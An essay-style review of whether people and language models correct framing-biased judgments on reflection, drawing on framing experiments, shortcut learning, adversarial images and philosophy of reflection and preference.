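# Reflective correction of biased judgments in people and language models

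## The claim that people correct biased judgments and models do not

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts or options in different words. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than four decades, mostly with short written problems about money, medicine and lives at risk. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer a question differently when it is reworded, but the significance of this resemblance is disputed. On one view, the resemblance is superficial because a person who learns that wording alone changed their judgment will reject and correct it, while a neural network has no equivalent way to correct itself. This view matters for an older question in cognitive science and philosophy about whether a network that sorts things into "cow" and "not a cow", or "better" and "worse", has the concepts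 that people express with those words.

### The disease problem

The standard example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 students read about lives saved, while another group read about deaths.

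| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people live (72% chose it) | B: 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does (28%) |
| Lives lost | C: 400 people die (22%) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

If 600 people will otherwise die, then saving 200 means losing 400, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so there is nothing wrong with preferring either option. But most people chose the sure option when they read about saving people and the gamble when they read about people dying. This violates what decision theorists call invariance, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on how they are described. Each student saw only one wording (a between-subjects design), so the inconsistency is between groups, and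 no individual in the table contradicted himself.

Tversky and Kahneman compared framing effects to the way perspective changes how things look. The comparison fits what follows because a near hill can look taller than a far mountain even to someone who knows the mountain is taller.

Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, raised a serious objection to treating the flip as an error. They pointed out that the story gives no reason why saving 200 people should doom the other 400. A reader might picture those deaths happening at some vague later time, or not picture them at all. They gave 320 psychology students eight problems of this type, four about lives and four about property. Half the students got a version with the missing explanation, for instance that there is only enough medicine for 200 patients, and that splitting it among all 600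 would probably leave everyone with too small a dose. Without the explanation, 64% took the sure option under the positive wording and 36% under the negative one. With it, the figures were 48% and 46%, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. So at least some of the framing effect may come from people filling in an incomplete story in different ways, and to that extent there is less of a mistake for reflection to correct.

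### Shortcuts in neural networks

The evidence about models began with work on images. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the program gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule it learns, and that rule can be wrong. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They use "shortcut" for a rule that gives right answers on familiar cases by relying on a feature irrelevant to the task, and that fails when the feature no longer predicts the right answer.

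For example, a network can label photographs of cows very well and still fail on a cow standing on a beach, because most cows in its training photographs stood on grass and it learned to rely heavily on the grass. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind won't expose the problem, since those cows are on grass too. The test has to include photographs of cows without grass or grass without cows.

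Language models can also rely on superficial cues in text. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which the language model BERT had to find the correct line of argument. The presence of the word "not" was enough to do better than chance, and when researchers removed such cues from the data, performance fell to chance. An evaluative shortcut is reliance on a cue of this kind when judging what is good, right or preferable. For example, a model that favors whichever disease program is described with the word "saved" would be using an evaluative shortcut.

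Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like these that we shouldn't credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, a rule they adapt from animal psychology. They think animals and people take shortcuts too. In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in color, despite having poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The source for this is a personal communication, so it is only an anecdote. Students who memorize a chapter the night before a multiple-choice exam are doing something similar.

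### Slow thinking and its possible counterpart in models

Dual-process theory is the usual reason for expecting people to overcome their own mental shortcuts. This family of views in psychology divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, effortful kind. Fast thinking produces a first answer without any feeling of effort. People can use slow thinking to follow a rule, check that first answer and sometimes override it. In the disease problem, the fast part would be the attraction to "saved" and the aversion to "die", and the slow part would be subtracting 200 from 600, which shows that the programs match.

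People can override a first impression without losing it. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them, even though you no longer believe they are. The theory also readily allows for failure, because slow thinking may never start, or may only produce reasons for the answer the person already has.

A language model produces text in pieces about a word long and does a fixed amount of computation for each piece. If it has to reply with a single letter, A or B, it must do all the work in the computation before that letter. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through a question before answering. Everything the model has already written becomes input for what comes next, so writing "600 minus 200 leaves 400" can influence the final letter. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers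 commonly do this by rewarding chains that end in a correct result. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, which it cannot do for a choice such as whether to gamble with 600 lives.

Researchers need to measure whether a model's chain of thought works as a check on its judgments before calling it slow thinking. Even a long chain can justify whatever answer the question's wording favored from the start, and it can leave out the factor that produced that answer.

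### How the dispute goes

Critics of neural networks have taken shortcuts and similar failures as evidence that the networks lack humanlike concepts. They argue that a network with the concept of a cow would recognize one on a beach. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) quotes several researchers who draw such conclusions, including one group that saw in these failures "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". The same reasoning extends to values. If a model's verdict on a medical program changes when the same outcomes are described in terms of people who "die" rather than people "saved", perhaps the model was responding only to the wording and not to the outcomes.

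Changes that should be irrelevant can sway people's judgments too. The disease problem shows this for wording. It was harder to show for images, because the most dramatic failures in computer vision, adversarial examples, seemed not to affect people. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, in a carefully calculated way, so that a network misclassifies it.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial images on people. They computed alterations designed to fool ten image networks at once, with a filter in front of the networks to imitate the blur of the human eye. Then 38 people saw the images for about 63 milliseconds each. After each image, random patterns appeared for a fifth of a second to cut off further visual processing, and the participants pressed one of two buttons, such as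 "cat" or "dog".

In one condition, neither of the two labels people could choose was correct. For example, the picture might show an airplane with an alteration that pushes networks toward "dog". If the alteration had no effect on people, they would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted label more often than that, whether the labels were for pets, spiders and snakes, or vegetables. In another condition, one of the labels was correct, and people made more mistakes on altered images than on images with the same alteration added upside down. This difference means the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

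This bears on reflection because taking a longer look is the closest visual equivalent of thinking twice. Elsayed and colleagues report that their alterations generally do not fool people who have no time limit. The evidence is thin. It consists mostly of the researchers' own inspection of the images, which they invite readers to repeat, plus an email survey of 13 participants about one picture, a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake. They also show a cat, not used in the experiment, that still looks like a dog after long inspection. On the trials with no right answer, the bias toward the targeted label was statistically significant in fast responses but not in slow ones. This does not establish that taking longer reduced the bias, because everybody saw each picture for the same brief time and the researchers did not assign anyone to respond slowly. An alteration that happened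 to work well may have made viewers both more confident and quicker, which is how the researchers interpret the link between speed and bias.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a longer look might help, and only the first fits the view that people correct themselves. Feedback in the brain, which has little time to act during a brief glimpse, may make people more robust. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may remain highly vulnerable, but to different alterations that can't be computed using networks without such feedback.

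Later work suggested that the human weakness is more general, though slight. Google DeepMind (2024) reported experiments in which subtle alterations of this kind systematically influenced human judgments. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the results, reports a bias of about 2 to 3 percent for a very small alteration.

Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but networks confidently label them "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". These networks have to pick a label from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone (2019) put people in the same position in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, and participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The extent of the agreement is disputed, but the reviewers of a critical re-analysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, observed that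 it still found agreement significantly above chance.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses this result to defend the networks in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), but his argument also provides the best material for the other side. He notes that people who pick "crossword puzzle" think the pattern resembles a crossword puzzle, not that it is one, much as people can see a duck in an inkblot without taking it for a duck. Networks may identify the resemblance correctly but lack the means to distinguish resembling a thing from being one. Buckner adds that nobody had tried to train them to make this distinction.

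The reply is that people feel drawn to the answer suggested by the pattern, or by the word "saved", and then decide against it.

### The rejoinder in steps

Put into premises, the rejoinder runs as follows.

1. When people learn that wording alone moved a judgment, they reject the wording as a reason for it.
2. Reflection then removes the influence of the wording.
3. Language models have no counterpart to this process.
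4. Whether a system can correct itself in this way bears on whether it has the concept it appears to apply.

The conclusion is that framing effects count against a model's grasp of what is better or worse, but not against a person's. The process in question, reflective correction, consists of noticing that an irrelevant factor changed a judgment, revising the judgment for that reason, and standing by the revision.

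This argument is a reconstruction, and neither Buckner nor Firestone puts forward all of it. The distinction between resembling and being is Buckner's, the contrast between a glimpse and a longer look comes from Elsayed and colleagues, and the fourth premise relies on a distinction that Firestone borrows from linguistics. Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability, in which people are dispassionate thinkers with direct access to their own motives. He would probably be the first to object to this argument, because the person in premises 1 and 2 looks a lot like that picture.

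One premise of the claim is that people reject wording as a reason for changing their answer. This may be trivially true when only the words change. The finding by Jou and colleagues complicates it, because people who understood the two versions of the story differently can reasonably say that they were answering different questions. The direct test is to show people their own conflicting answers side by side and ask what they want to do about them. If many understand that the options match and still keep both answers, the premise is doubtful.

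The claim also assumes that reflection removes the influence of wording. People can rate the wording as irrelevant and still be influenced by it, so accepting the first premise does not establish this one. Jou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the framing effect persisted even when the same person answered both versions of a problem. Their own participants had to write a reason for every choice and still showed a gap of 28 percentage points in the unexplained problems. Neither finding is decisive, because a person can answer two versions without noticing that they match, and a reason written beside a choice may be an afterthought.

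Choice blindness, which Buckner describes, is more worrying. Experimenters ask people to choose between items, distract them, hand them the item they did not choose, and ask them to explain their choice. Most people explain it readily, often without noticing the switch, so looking for reasons does not reliably catch errors. Testing whether people correct biased judgments requires experiments that make them think longer, or teach them about framing, and then measure whether the gap between their answers to different wordings shrinks. A smaller gap would not be enough to show correction, because people could be repeating whatever answer the first wording produced.

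In 2020, the claim that models have no counterpart to reflective correction was close to true because of how they were built, at least for the systems in dispute. The image networks that Firestone discusses pass information in one direction, from picture to label, and he suggests that they correspond better to fast, early vision than to slower and more flexible thought. Buckner deliberately left language models out of his comparison. Reasoning models came later, and whether they correct biased judgments is an empirical question. Researchers can test this by giving one model both wordings of a question, with its chain of thought switched on and off, and comparing the gap between its answers in each condition. They can also ask a model to review its own answer. Before counting a smaller gap as reflective correction, they would need to check whether the reasons in the text played any part in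 producing the answer, and whether the correction persists when the question is asked again in a new conversation.

**The difference bears on having the concept.** This premise is partly philosophical, and no experiment alone can settle it. Its best support is the distinction Firestone borrows between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one natural sign of this is that she will correct herself. If the disease problem is similar, the flip is a slip, and reflection brings out what the person really thinks about the outcomes.

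But Firestone's other examples count against making self-correction a requirement. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, and they cannot explain or take back the mistake. Psychologists still credit them with some knowledge of gravity because they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Researchers could detect this knowledge once they had a test that the babies' poor motor control could not spoil. A model that has to answer with one letter may be in a comparable position, and a chain of thought may be the better test. Requiring self-correction would also, awkwardly, imply that any adult who stands by both answers to the disease problem does not understand what it is for one outcome to be better than another.

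Firestone advises matching the conditions before interpreting a difference between people and models. For framing, that would mean comparing a hurried person with a model that answers at once, and a person with time to think with a model that reasons first. A difference can remain even after matching. In one study he cites, researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, with the same two possible answers that people have. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

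## What counts as correcting a judgment on reflection

Suppose that on Monday a student reads the disease problem worded in terms of lives saved and picks the sure program. On Wednesday she reads it worded in terms of deaths and picks the gamble. On Friday a friend shows her the two versions side by side.

She may notice that the programs are the same and that the wording influenced her. She may revise one of her answers. She may endorse the revision, meaning that after thinking it over she approves of the new answer or of how she reached it. She may also retain it, giving the same answer a month later or avoiding the same mistake in a new problem about factory jobs "kept" or "lost".

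She can do some of these without the others. She can notice the conflict and keep both answers. She can change an answer without noticing anything about the wording, because being asked again made her think she had got it wrong. She can approve of an answer she never examined, as people do in the choice-blindness experiments when they defend an item they didn't pick. Or she can do all of them on Friday and return to her old pair of answers by next month. Reflective correction does not strictly require her to retain the new answer, but a correction that lasts only while both sheets are in front of her has little value.

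A judgment can be corrected even if the wording still makes one option sound worse. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person is no longer mistaken about their length. Similarly, "400 people will die" can still sound worse than "200 people will live" to someone who now treats them as the same outcome.

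*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) recounts a similar experience described by the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. The economist Maurice Allais had given him two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain (gamble 1) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (gamble 2). The second was between an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (gamble 4). Savage preferred gambles 1 and 4, as many people do, but that pair of preferences violated his own axioms of rational choice. So he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

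| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so Savage reasoned that only the first eleven should matter. On those eleven, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. He then asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance at $2,500,000, decided he would not, and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error" but still felt drawn to his original preferences.

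Savage noticed that his preferences conflicted, revised one of them and endorsed the change, though he still felt the pull of his original choice. But he had no independent check like the ruler. Infante and colleagues point out that his question about the sure $500,000 only added a third preference to the two that already clashed, and he let it decide because he trusted it more. They see nothing wrong with that, but no reason to think it leads to the uniquely correct answer.

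### Why reflection might have authority

If there is no external standard for measuring preferences, something else must justify letting reflection overrule a first reaction. One candidate comes from the philosophy of free will. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished between wanting to do something and having an attitude toward that want. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants the craving not to be what moves him. Frankfurt called this second want a second-order volition. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines it as wanting a desire to be your will, meaning the desire that actually produces your action. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a creature that has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

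Frankfurt was writing about desires, but his idea applies fairly easily to judgments. A person who feels drawn to the sure program by the word "saved", and would rather not have a word decide the matter, resembles the unwilling addict. This helps explain what endorsement involves, since she can disapprove of what moved her as well as of the answer it produced. But a second-order attitude is one more attitude. If it needs a third to support it, there is no obvious place to stop, and if it doesn't, it isn't clear why it should outrank the craving.

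In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) tries to say where reflection stops. She starts from people's ability to turn their attention to their own perceptions and desires. Once someone steps back from an impulse and examines it, the impulse no longer settles what to do, and she needs a reason. For Korsgaard, calling something a reason means that it has survived this scrutiny. The test, which she takes from Kant, is whether the person could adopt acting on the impulse as a law for herself, given how she sees herself (as a parent, a citizen, a member of humanity).

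In the disease problem, the candidate law would be something like "take the sure program when the report gives the number of survivors, and gamble when it gives the number of deaths". It is hard to imagine a public health official adopting this law, so the test explains fairly well why people reject wording as a reason. But the test does not determine which program the official should choose, because "always take the sure program" and "always gamble" could both pass.

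Korsgaard also distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power. People often fail to do what they have concluded they should do, but their guilt or regret shows that they still accept the conclusion as binding. This supports the premise that people reject wording as a reason for a judgment. It doesn't support the premise that reflection removes the influence of wording, since Korsgaard's account would still hold if framing effects survived any amount of thought.

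John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave a similar role to "considered judgments", the moral judgments people make in conditions where their sense of justice is likely to work without distortion. He set aside judgments made with hesitation, or by people who are upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. One then looks for principles that fit the remaining judgments, and revises the principles or the judgments where they conflict, until the two agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. Savage's attempt to reconcile his choices with his axioms looks a lot like this procedure.

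Rawls's conditions would not rule out most framing effects, though. The student with the two sheets could be calm and confident on both Monday and Wednesday, with nothing to gain from either program. Each of her answers would count as a considered judgment if she never saw the other one. She can resolve the conflict between them only after somebody puts the two wordings side by side.

### Reflection as one more fallible process

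In *On Reflection* (2012), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers expect far too much of reflection. They worry that an unexamined belief might be mistaken, so they ask people to check it. But checking is also a mental process that can go wrong. If a belief is defective just because nobody has checked it, then the check needs checking too, and so on without end. If the real concern is reliability, then reflection should be judged by its track record, like eyesight or a snap judgment. Kornblith thinks the psychological record is poor. People who look for the causes of a judgment they have made often come up with a plausible reason that did not cause it, and end up with the same judgment and more confidence in it.

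In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, Regina Rini argues that people cannot identify the idiosyncratic influences on their moral judgments by introspection, and that they may believe they have set those influences aside when they haven't.

This weakens Korsgaard's position less than it might seem to, because she denies that introspection gives certain knowledge of one's own mind, and her claim is about what a person has to treat as binding while deciding what to do. But calling a change a correction implies that the later judgment is better than the earlier one, and Kornblith seems right that authority in Korsgaard's sense doesn't guarantee that.

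His argument is also a reason to trust some acts of reflection more than others. When the student subtracts 200 from 600, she is reflecting, and anyone can check her arithmetic. If she asks herself whether the word "saved" swayed her and answers no, we have little reason to believe her. Friday differs from Monday mostly because she has two sheets with conflicting answers in her own handwriting, which she can read without introspection.

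### Whether a true preference lies underneath

The comparison with a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed" relied on the idea that reflection uncovers what the person wanted all along. Some economists take the same approach to inconsistent choices. They treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without it. Infante and colleagues object to this method, which is called preference purification.

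One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Others were given a mug and asked at which of the same prices they would sell it. In both groups a student left with either a mug or some money, so the choice was the same. The median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It would be hard to defend the difference in description as a reason for more than doubling the price, but that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

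To say which figure is the mistake, an economist has to assume that the student already has a correct underlying valuation. Infante and colleagues call the imagined owner of this valuation the inner rational agent, trapped in a "psychological shell" that distorts its decisions. They object that nobody has given a psychological account of this agent. Economists assume that its preferences are consistent and use human psychology only to explain departures from them.

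Infante and colleagues' best argument is a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe picks either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory, perfect self-control and every published fact about cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues think the position of the cake could still affect what he picks. The health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake may not determine which to choose, even for someone who knows everything about both. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of good reasoning by following his inclination, which is the same as Joe's. He could force himself to be consistent by making up a preference, arbitrarily if necessary, but it would be odd to say that Joe had this preference all along.

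Infante and colleagues doubt that dual-process theory can solve this problem by treating slow thinking as the inner agent and fast thinking as the shell. They argue that slow thinking is probably a late addition in evolution that supports the older system, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. Daniel Kahneman, who popularized the theory, was at least as skeptical about some framing effects. *Framing Effects* quotes his view that in these cases the frame does not mask or distort an underlying preference, because "our preferences are about framed problems". The lecture notes add that there isn't enough evidence to say whether this is true of moral judgments.

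A defender of purification can give up the idea of an inner agent and still say that inconsistent preferences are faulty, just as contradictory beliefs are faulty whatever the believer's psychology. That seems fair, and it implies that the student's pair of answers is wrong, but not which answer she should give up. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases have an outside standard. A household that pays more than it needs to for exactly the same electricity has made a mistake, because everyone agrees that paying less is better. The choice between saving 200 people for sure and gambling on saving 600 has no such standard, so we can reasonably require only that the wording no longer determine her choice after reflection, not that she arrive at the right program.

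### Whether framing effects are errors at all

This assumes that the student's two answers conflict. The psychologist David Mandel doubts that they do. He argues that people read the gain wording, "200 people will be saved", as "at least 200 will be saved", and the loss wording, "400 people will die", as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the sure program might save more than 200 people under the gain wording and fewer than 200 under the loss wording, so it would be sensible to prefer it only under the gain wording.

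Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". Simmons and Nelson (2013) report his results and their own replication attempt in *Exactly*. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants took the sure program under the gain wording and 26% under the loss wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the change was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson ran the experiment with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in his classes. In the two most recent, with 250 students in total, 63% took the sure program under the gain wording and 25% under the loss wording. Mandel published a reply disputing the replication, but on these numbers the "at least" reading does not explain most of the effect.

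Researchers can also test the "at least" reading without rewording the scenarios, by showing each person both versions. "At least 200 saved" is a better outcome than "at least 400 dead" whichever one a person reads first, so if people read the numbers this way, the sure program should be more popular under the gain wording in the second scenario as well as in the first. If people mostly repeat their first answer, as some experiments have found, the pattern will not persist in the second scenario, and the "at least" reading cannot be the whole explanation. This test is not quite decisive, because someone who did read the numbers that way might repeat an answer to look consistent.

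Even if Mandel is right about how people read the numbers, their choices may still be irrational, because a misreading can explain a choice without justifying it. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, notes that it is unclear whether the "at least" explanation makes the choices rational. However, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cautions that violating a norm of rationality in a contrived experiment doesn't show that people will do badly in their natural environment.

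Mandel's defense is that people don't see the two options as the same. Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, makes the bolder claim that a person can know the options are the same, prefer one description to the other, and still be rational. In his example, Macbeth prefers doing his duty as a subject to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, even though he knows that bravely taking the throne is murdering the king. Bermúdez holds that such preferences can be appropriate because each description highlights real reasons that the other makes less prominent. His more everyday example is self-control, where people deliberately redescribe a temptation in order to resist it.

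If he is right, keeping both answers after noticing the conflict is not always a failure of reflection. One objection is that once Macbeth has both descriptions in view, he can weigh all the reasons together (duty, ambition, the murder) and should arrive at a single ranking. That depends on whether there is a neutral description in which to weigh them. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach for the view that decision theory can't just assume there is one, since whether two options count as "the same thing" depends on how the theorist divides up the world.

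However, the defense does little to justify the student's flip in the disease problem. Bermúdez treats that problem as the simplest case, where the frame merely primes a response, unlike cases where frames bring out reasons. It is hard to name a reason for gambling that "400 people will die" brings out and that a person who had thought about "200 people will be saved" would want to keep. So it is reasonable to keep treating the flip as an error in the disease problem, at least when the sheet spells out what happens to everyone.

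### How many judgments a frame decides

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong drew a sweeping conclusion from such errors. He counts order effects as framing effects, and he uses "moral intuitions" to mean moral beliefs that a person holds without inferring them from anything else. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument in five steps.

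1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can also infer them from something else.
2. When framing sways an intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing sways our moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware that it does.
5. So in all those situations our moral intuitions need support from inference before they are justified.

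Demaree-Cotton replies that the second step ignores the size of the effects. A frame that changes one judgment in a hundred hardly makes the other ninety-nine unreliable. She argues that reliability depends on how likely a person is to have judged differently under the other frame, which she estimates from the gap between groups. In one experiment, people judged a man who lies to sell a car that is likely to break down. Of those who read the version with a stranger first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the version with a friend first. So the order decided the judgment for about 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%. Across the thirty statistically significant effects she collected, an average of 80% of judgments stayed the same. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong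 had suggested would be too high for a belief to be justified.

Demaree-Cotton is right that we learn very little from the existence of an effect without knowing its size, but the 80% figure comes almost entirely from order effects. The few wording effects came from changing who acts in the story from "Jim" or "John" to "you", and she herself doubts that this change is morally irrelevant. She left out the disease problem because it asks for a choice rather than a moral verdict. Applying her method to the original disease figures (72% and 22% for the sure program) would give 50%, which is past Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold.

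The gap between groups is also only the minimum share of people who would change their judgment. It equals the actual share if everyone who changes does so in the same direction, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the groups are at 88% and 66%, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have changed. And as Demaree-Cotton acknowledges, an average of 20% could mean that everybody is swayed a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time.

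The most important weakness is that she describes judgments that stay the same under both frames as "80% reliable". Someone can give the same wrong answer both times. Giving the same answer shows that this particular frame didn't decide the judgment, but it is not evidence that the judgment was correct.

### Consistency without correction

Within-subjects experiments, which show each person both wordings, usually test for frame consistency, meaning the same substantive answer to both. An invented example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose 200 people answer both versions of the disease problem, with 100 randomly assigned to start with each wording.

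| Wording seen first | Safe option under both | Risky option under both |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (100 people) | 65 | 35 |
| Loss (100 people) | 35 | 65 |

All 200 people are consistent. The framing effect also disappears when the researcher pools their answers, because 100 people (65 + 35) choose the safe option under the gain wording and 100 choose it under the loss wording. A researcher could easily report this as a success for reflection.

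But 65% of the people who started with the gain wording ended up choosing the safe option, compared to 35% of those who started with the loss wording. A coin toss decided which wording each person saw first, so the 30-point difference comes from that first wording, an effect called first-frame anchoring. If the coin had landed the other way, at least 30 in every 100 people would have finished with the opposite answer under both wordings. The wording influences people's final answers as much as it influenced their first ones, but the influence is now harder to see because each person gives the same answer under both wordings.

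Looking only at the second scenario reveals a reversed framing effect. There, 35% choose the safe option under the gain wording (these people started with the loss wording) and 65% choose it under the loss wording. Mandel's reading predicts that the safe option would still be more popular under the gain wording, so this comparison also helps to test his explanation.

Some of the people who repeated their first answer may have reflected quite carefully. One of them might notice that the programs match, see no reason to prefer either, and keep her first answer, much as SuperReasoner might make up a preference between cake and fruit. Her answers no longer conflict, but they still depend on which wording she saw first, and she would probably be annoyed to learn that.

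Consistency alone does not show correction. A researcher also has to check whether people who started with different wordings still answer differently. Even if they don't, the cause may not be reflective correction. If all 200 people adopted the rule "never gamble with lives", they would be consistent and the first wording would make no difference, but they might never have noticed that wording affects them. To distinguish this from reflective correction, a researcher needs evidence about why people changed their answers and what they do when they see a new problem in only one wording.

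## Experiments that make people think longer or know more

Wording usually affects moral judgments less than the original disease problem suggests. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that compared a positive description of some facts (lives saved) with a negative one (lives lost). When each person saw only one wording, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the sure option and the gamble are about equally popular overall, this corresponds to roughly 61% taking the gamble under one wording and 39% under the other. In the original disease problem, the figures were 78% and 28%.

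Even 0.50 is probably too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find little. When McDonald and colleagues plotted the results, small studies with weak effects were scarce, and a conspicuous cluster fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They then used a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the plot is symmetrical. It added 93, and the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. That estimate depends on a guess about unseen studies, and the method can be inaccurate when effects differ a lot between experiments, as they do here. The evidence is also narrow, since about 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a close variant.

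It is hard to show that reflection shrinks an already small effect. If the true effect is 0.22 and reflection halves it, a researcher would need around ten thousand participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change. So when a smaller experiment finds no benefit from reflection, the result is mainly evidence against a large benefit.

### Giving reasons for a choice

In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) tested whether people who think harder are less affected by framing. Several researchers took this as established by the early 2000s, but LeBoeuf and Shafir thought the evidence was thin and mixed. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven problems each, with each problem in one of two wordings. Besides the disease problem, these included a choice between surgery and radiation, described by survival rates or by death rates, and a question about whether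 a cut in real wages was fair. Half the students had to write a brief rationale for every choice. All of them filled in a questionnaire about need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

Wording affected students' answers in all seven problems. In the disease problem, 28% took the gamble when they read about people being saved, compared with 68% when they read about deaths. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests for interactions, mostly to check whether giving reasons or enjoying thinking changed the size of the framing effect. Only one was significant, and it ran counter to the idea that giving reasons reduces framing, because in the surgery problem the students who gave reasons showed a framing effect and the others did not. Students who enjoyed thinking were no less likely to choose the option the wording favored.

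In a second experiment, 292 students answered both wordings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. The researchers renamed the programs to make the repetition less obvious. This time, enjoying thought did make a difference. Among students who scored high on need for cognition, 79% chose the same program both times, compared with 65% of low scorers.

But the high scorers' first answers depended on the wording as much as everyone else's. LeBoeuf and Shafir conclude that these students avoided inconsistency but not the framing effect, and their figures allow a rough check. Overall, 25% of students took the gamble when they first read about lives saved, and 57% when they first read about deaths. Across both orders, 72% were consistent, and three quarters of the rest switched in the usual direction. If switching was equally common in both orders, about 18%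 of those who read about lives saved first took the gamble both times, compared with about 36% of those who read about deaths first. So more than half of the original 32-point gap came from first-frame anchoring among people who gave the same answer under both wordings.

To be consistent, students probably also had to recognize the problem when it came up again. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study in which participants saw the two wordings a week apart, and need for cognition made no difference to their consistency.

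### Thinking style

People who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it, so other measures might do better. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) tried several at once, first with 190 students and then with 316 online workers. One was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The others measured need for cognition, comfort with numbers, and willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. The second experiment added a questionnaire meant to detect an intuitive style of thinking.

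Before completing these measures, each participant read about a failing $600 investment and chose between a sure option and a gamble on keeping everything. Each read one of two versions, which described the sure option as either keeping or losing a fixed part of the money. None of the measures reliably predicted who would follow the wording by choosing the sure option in the "keep" version or the gamble in the "lose" version.

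This test is not very sensitive. A cautious person who would take the sure option under either wording counts as following the wording if she gets the "keep" version and as resisting it if she gets the "lose" version. Such people add noise that could hide a modest relationship. Still, Mandel and Kapler measured susceptibility to a single wording, and their result fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's finding that enjoying thinking helps only when a person sees both wordings.

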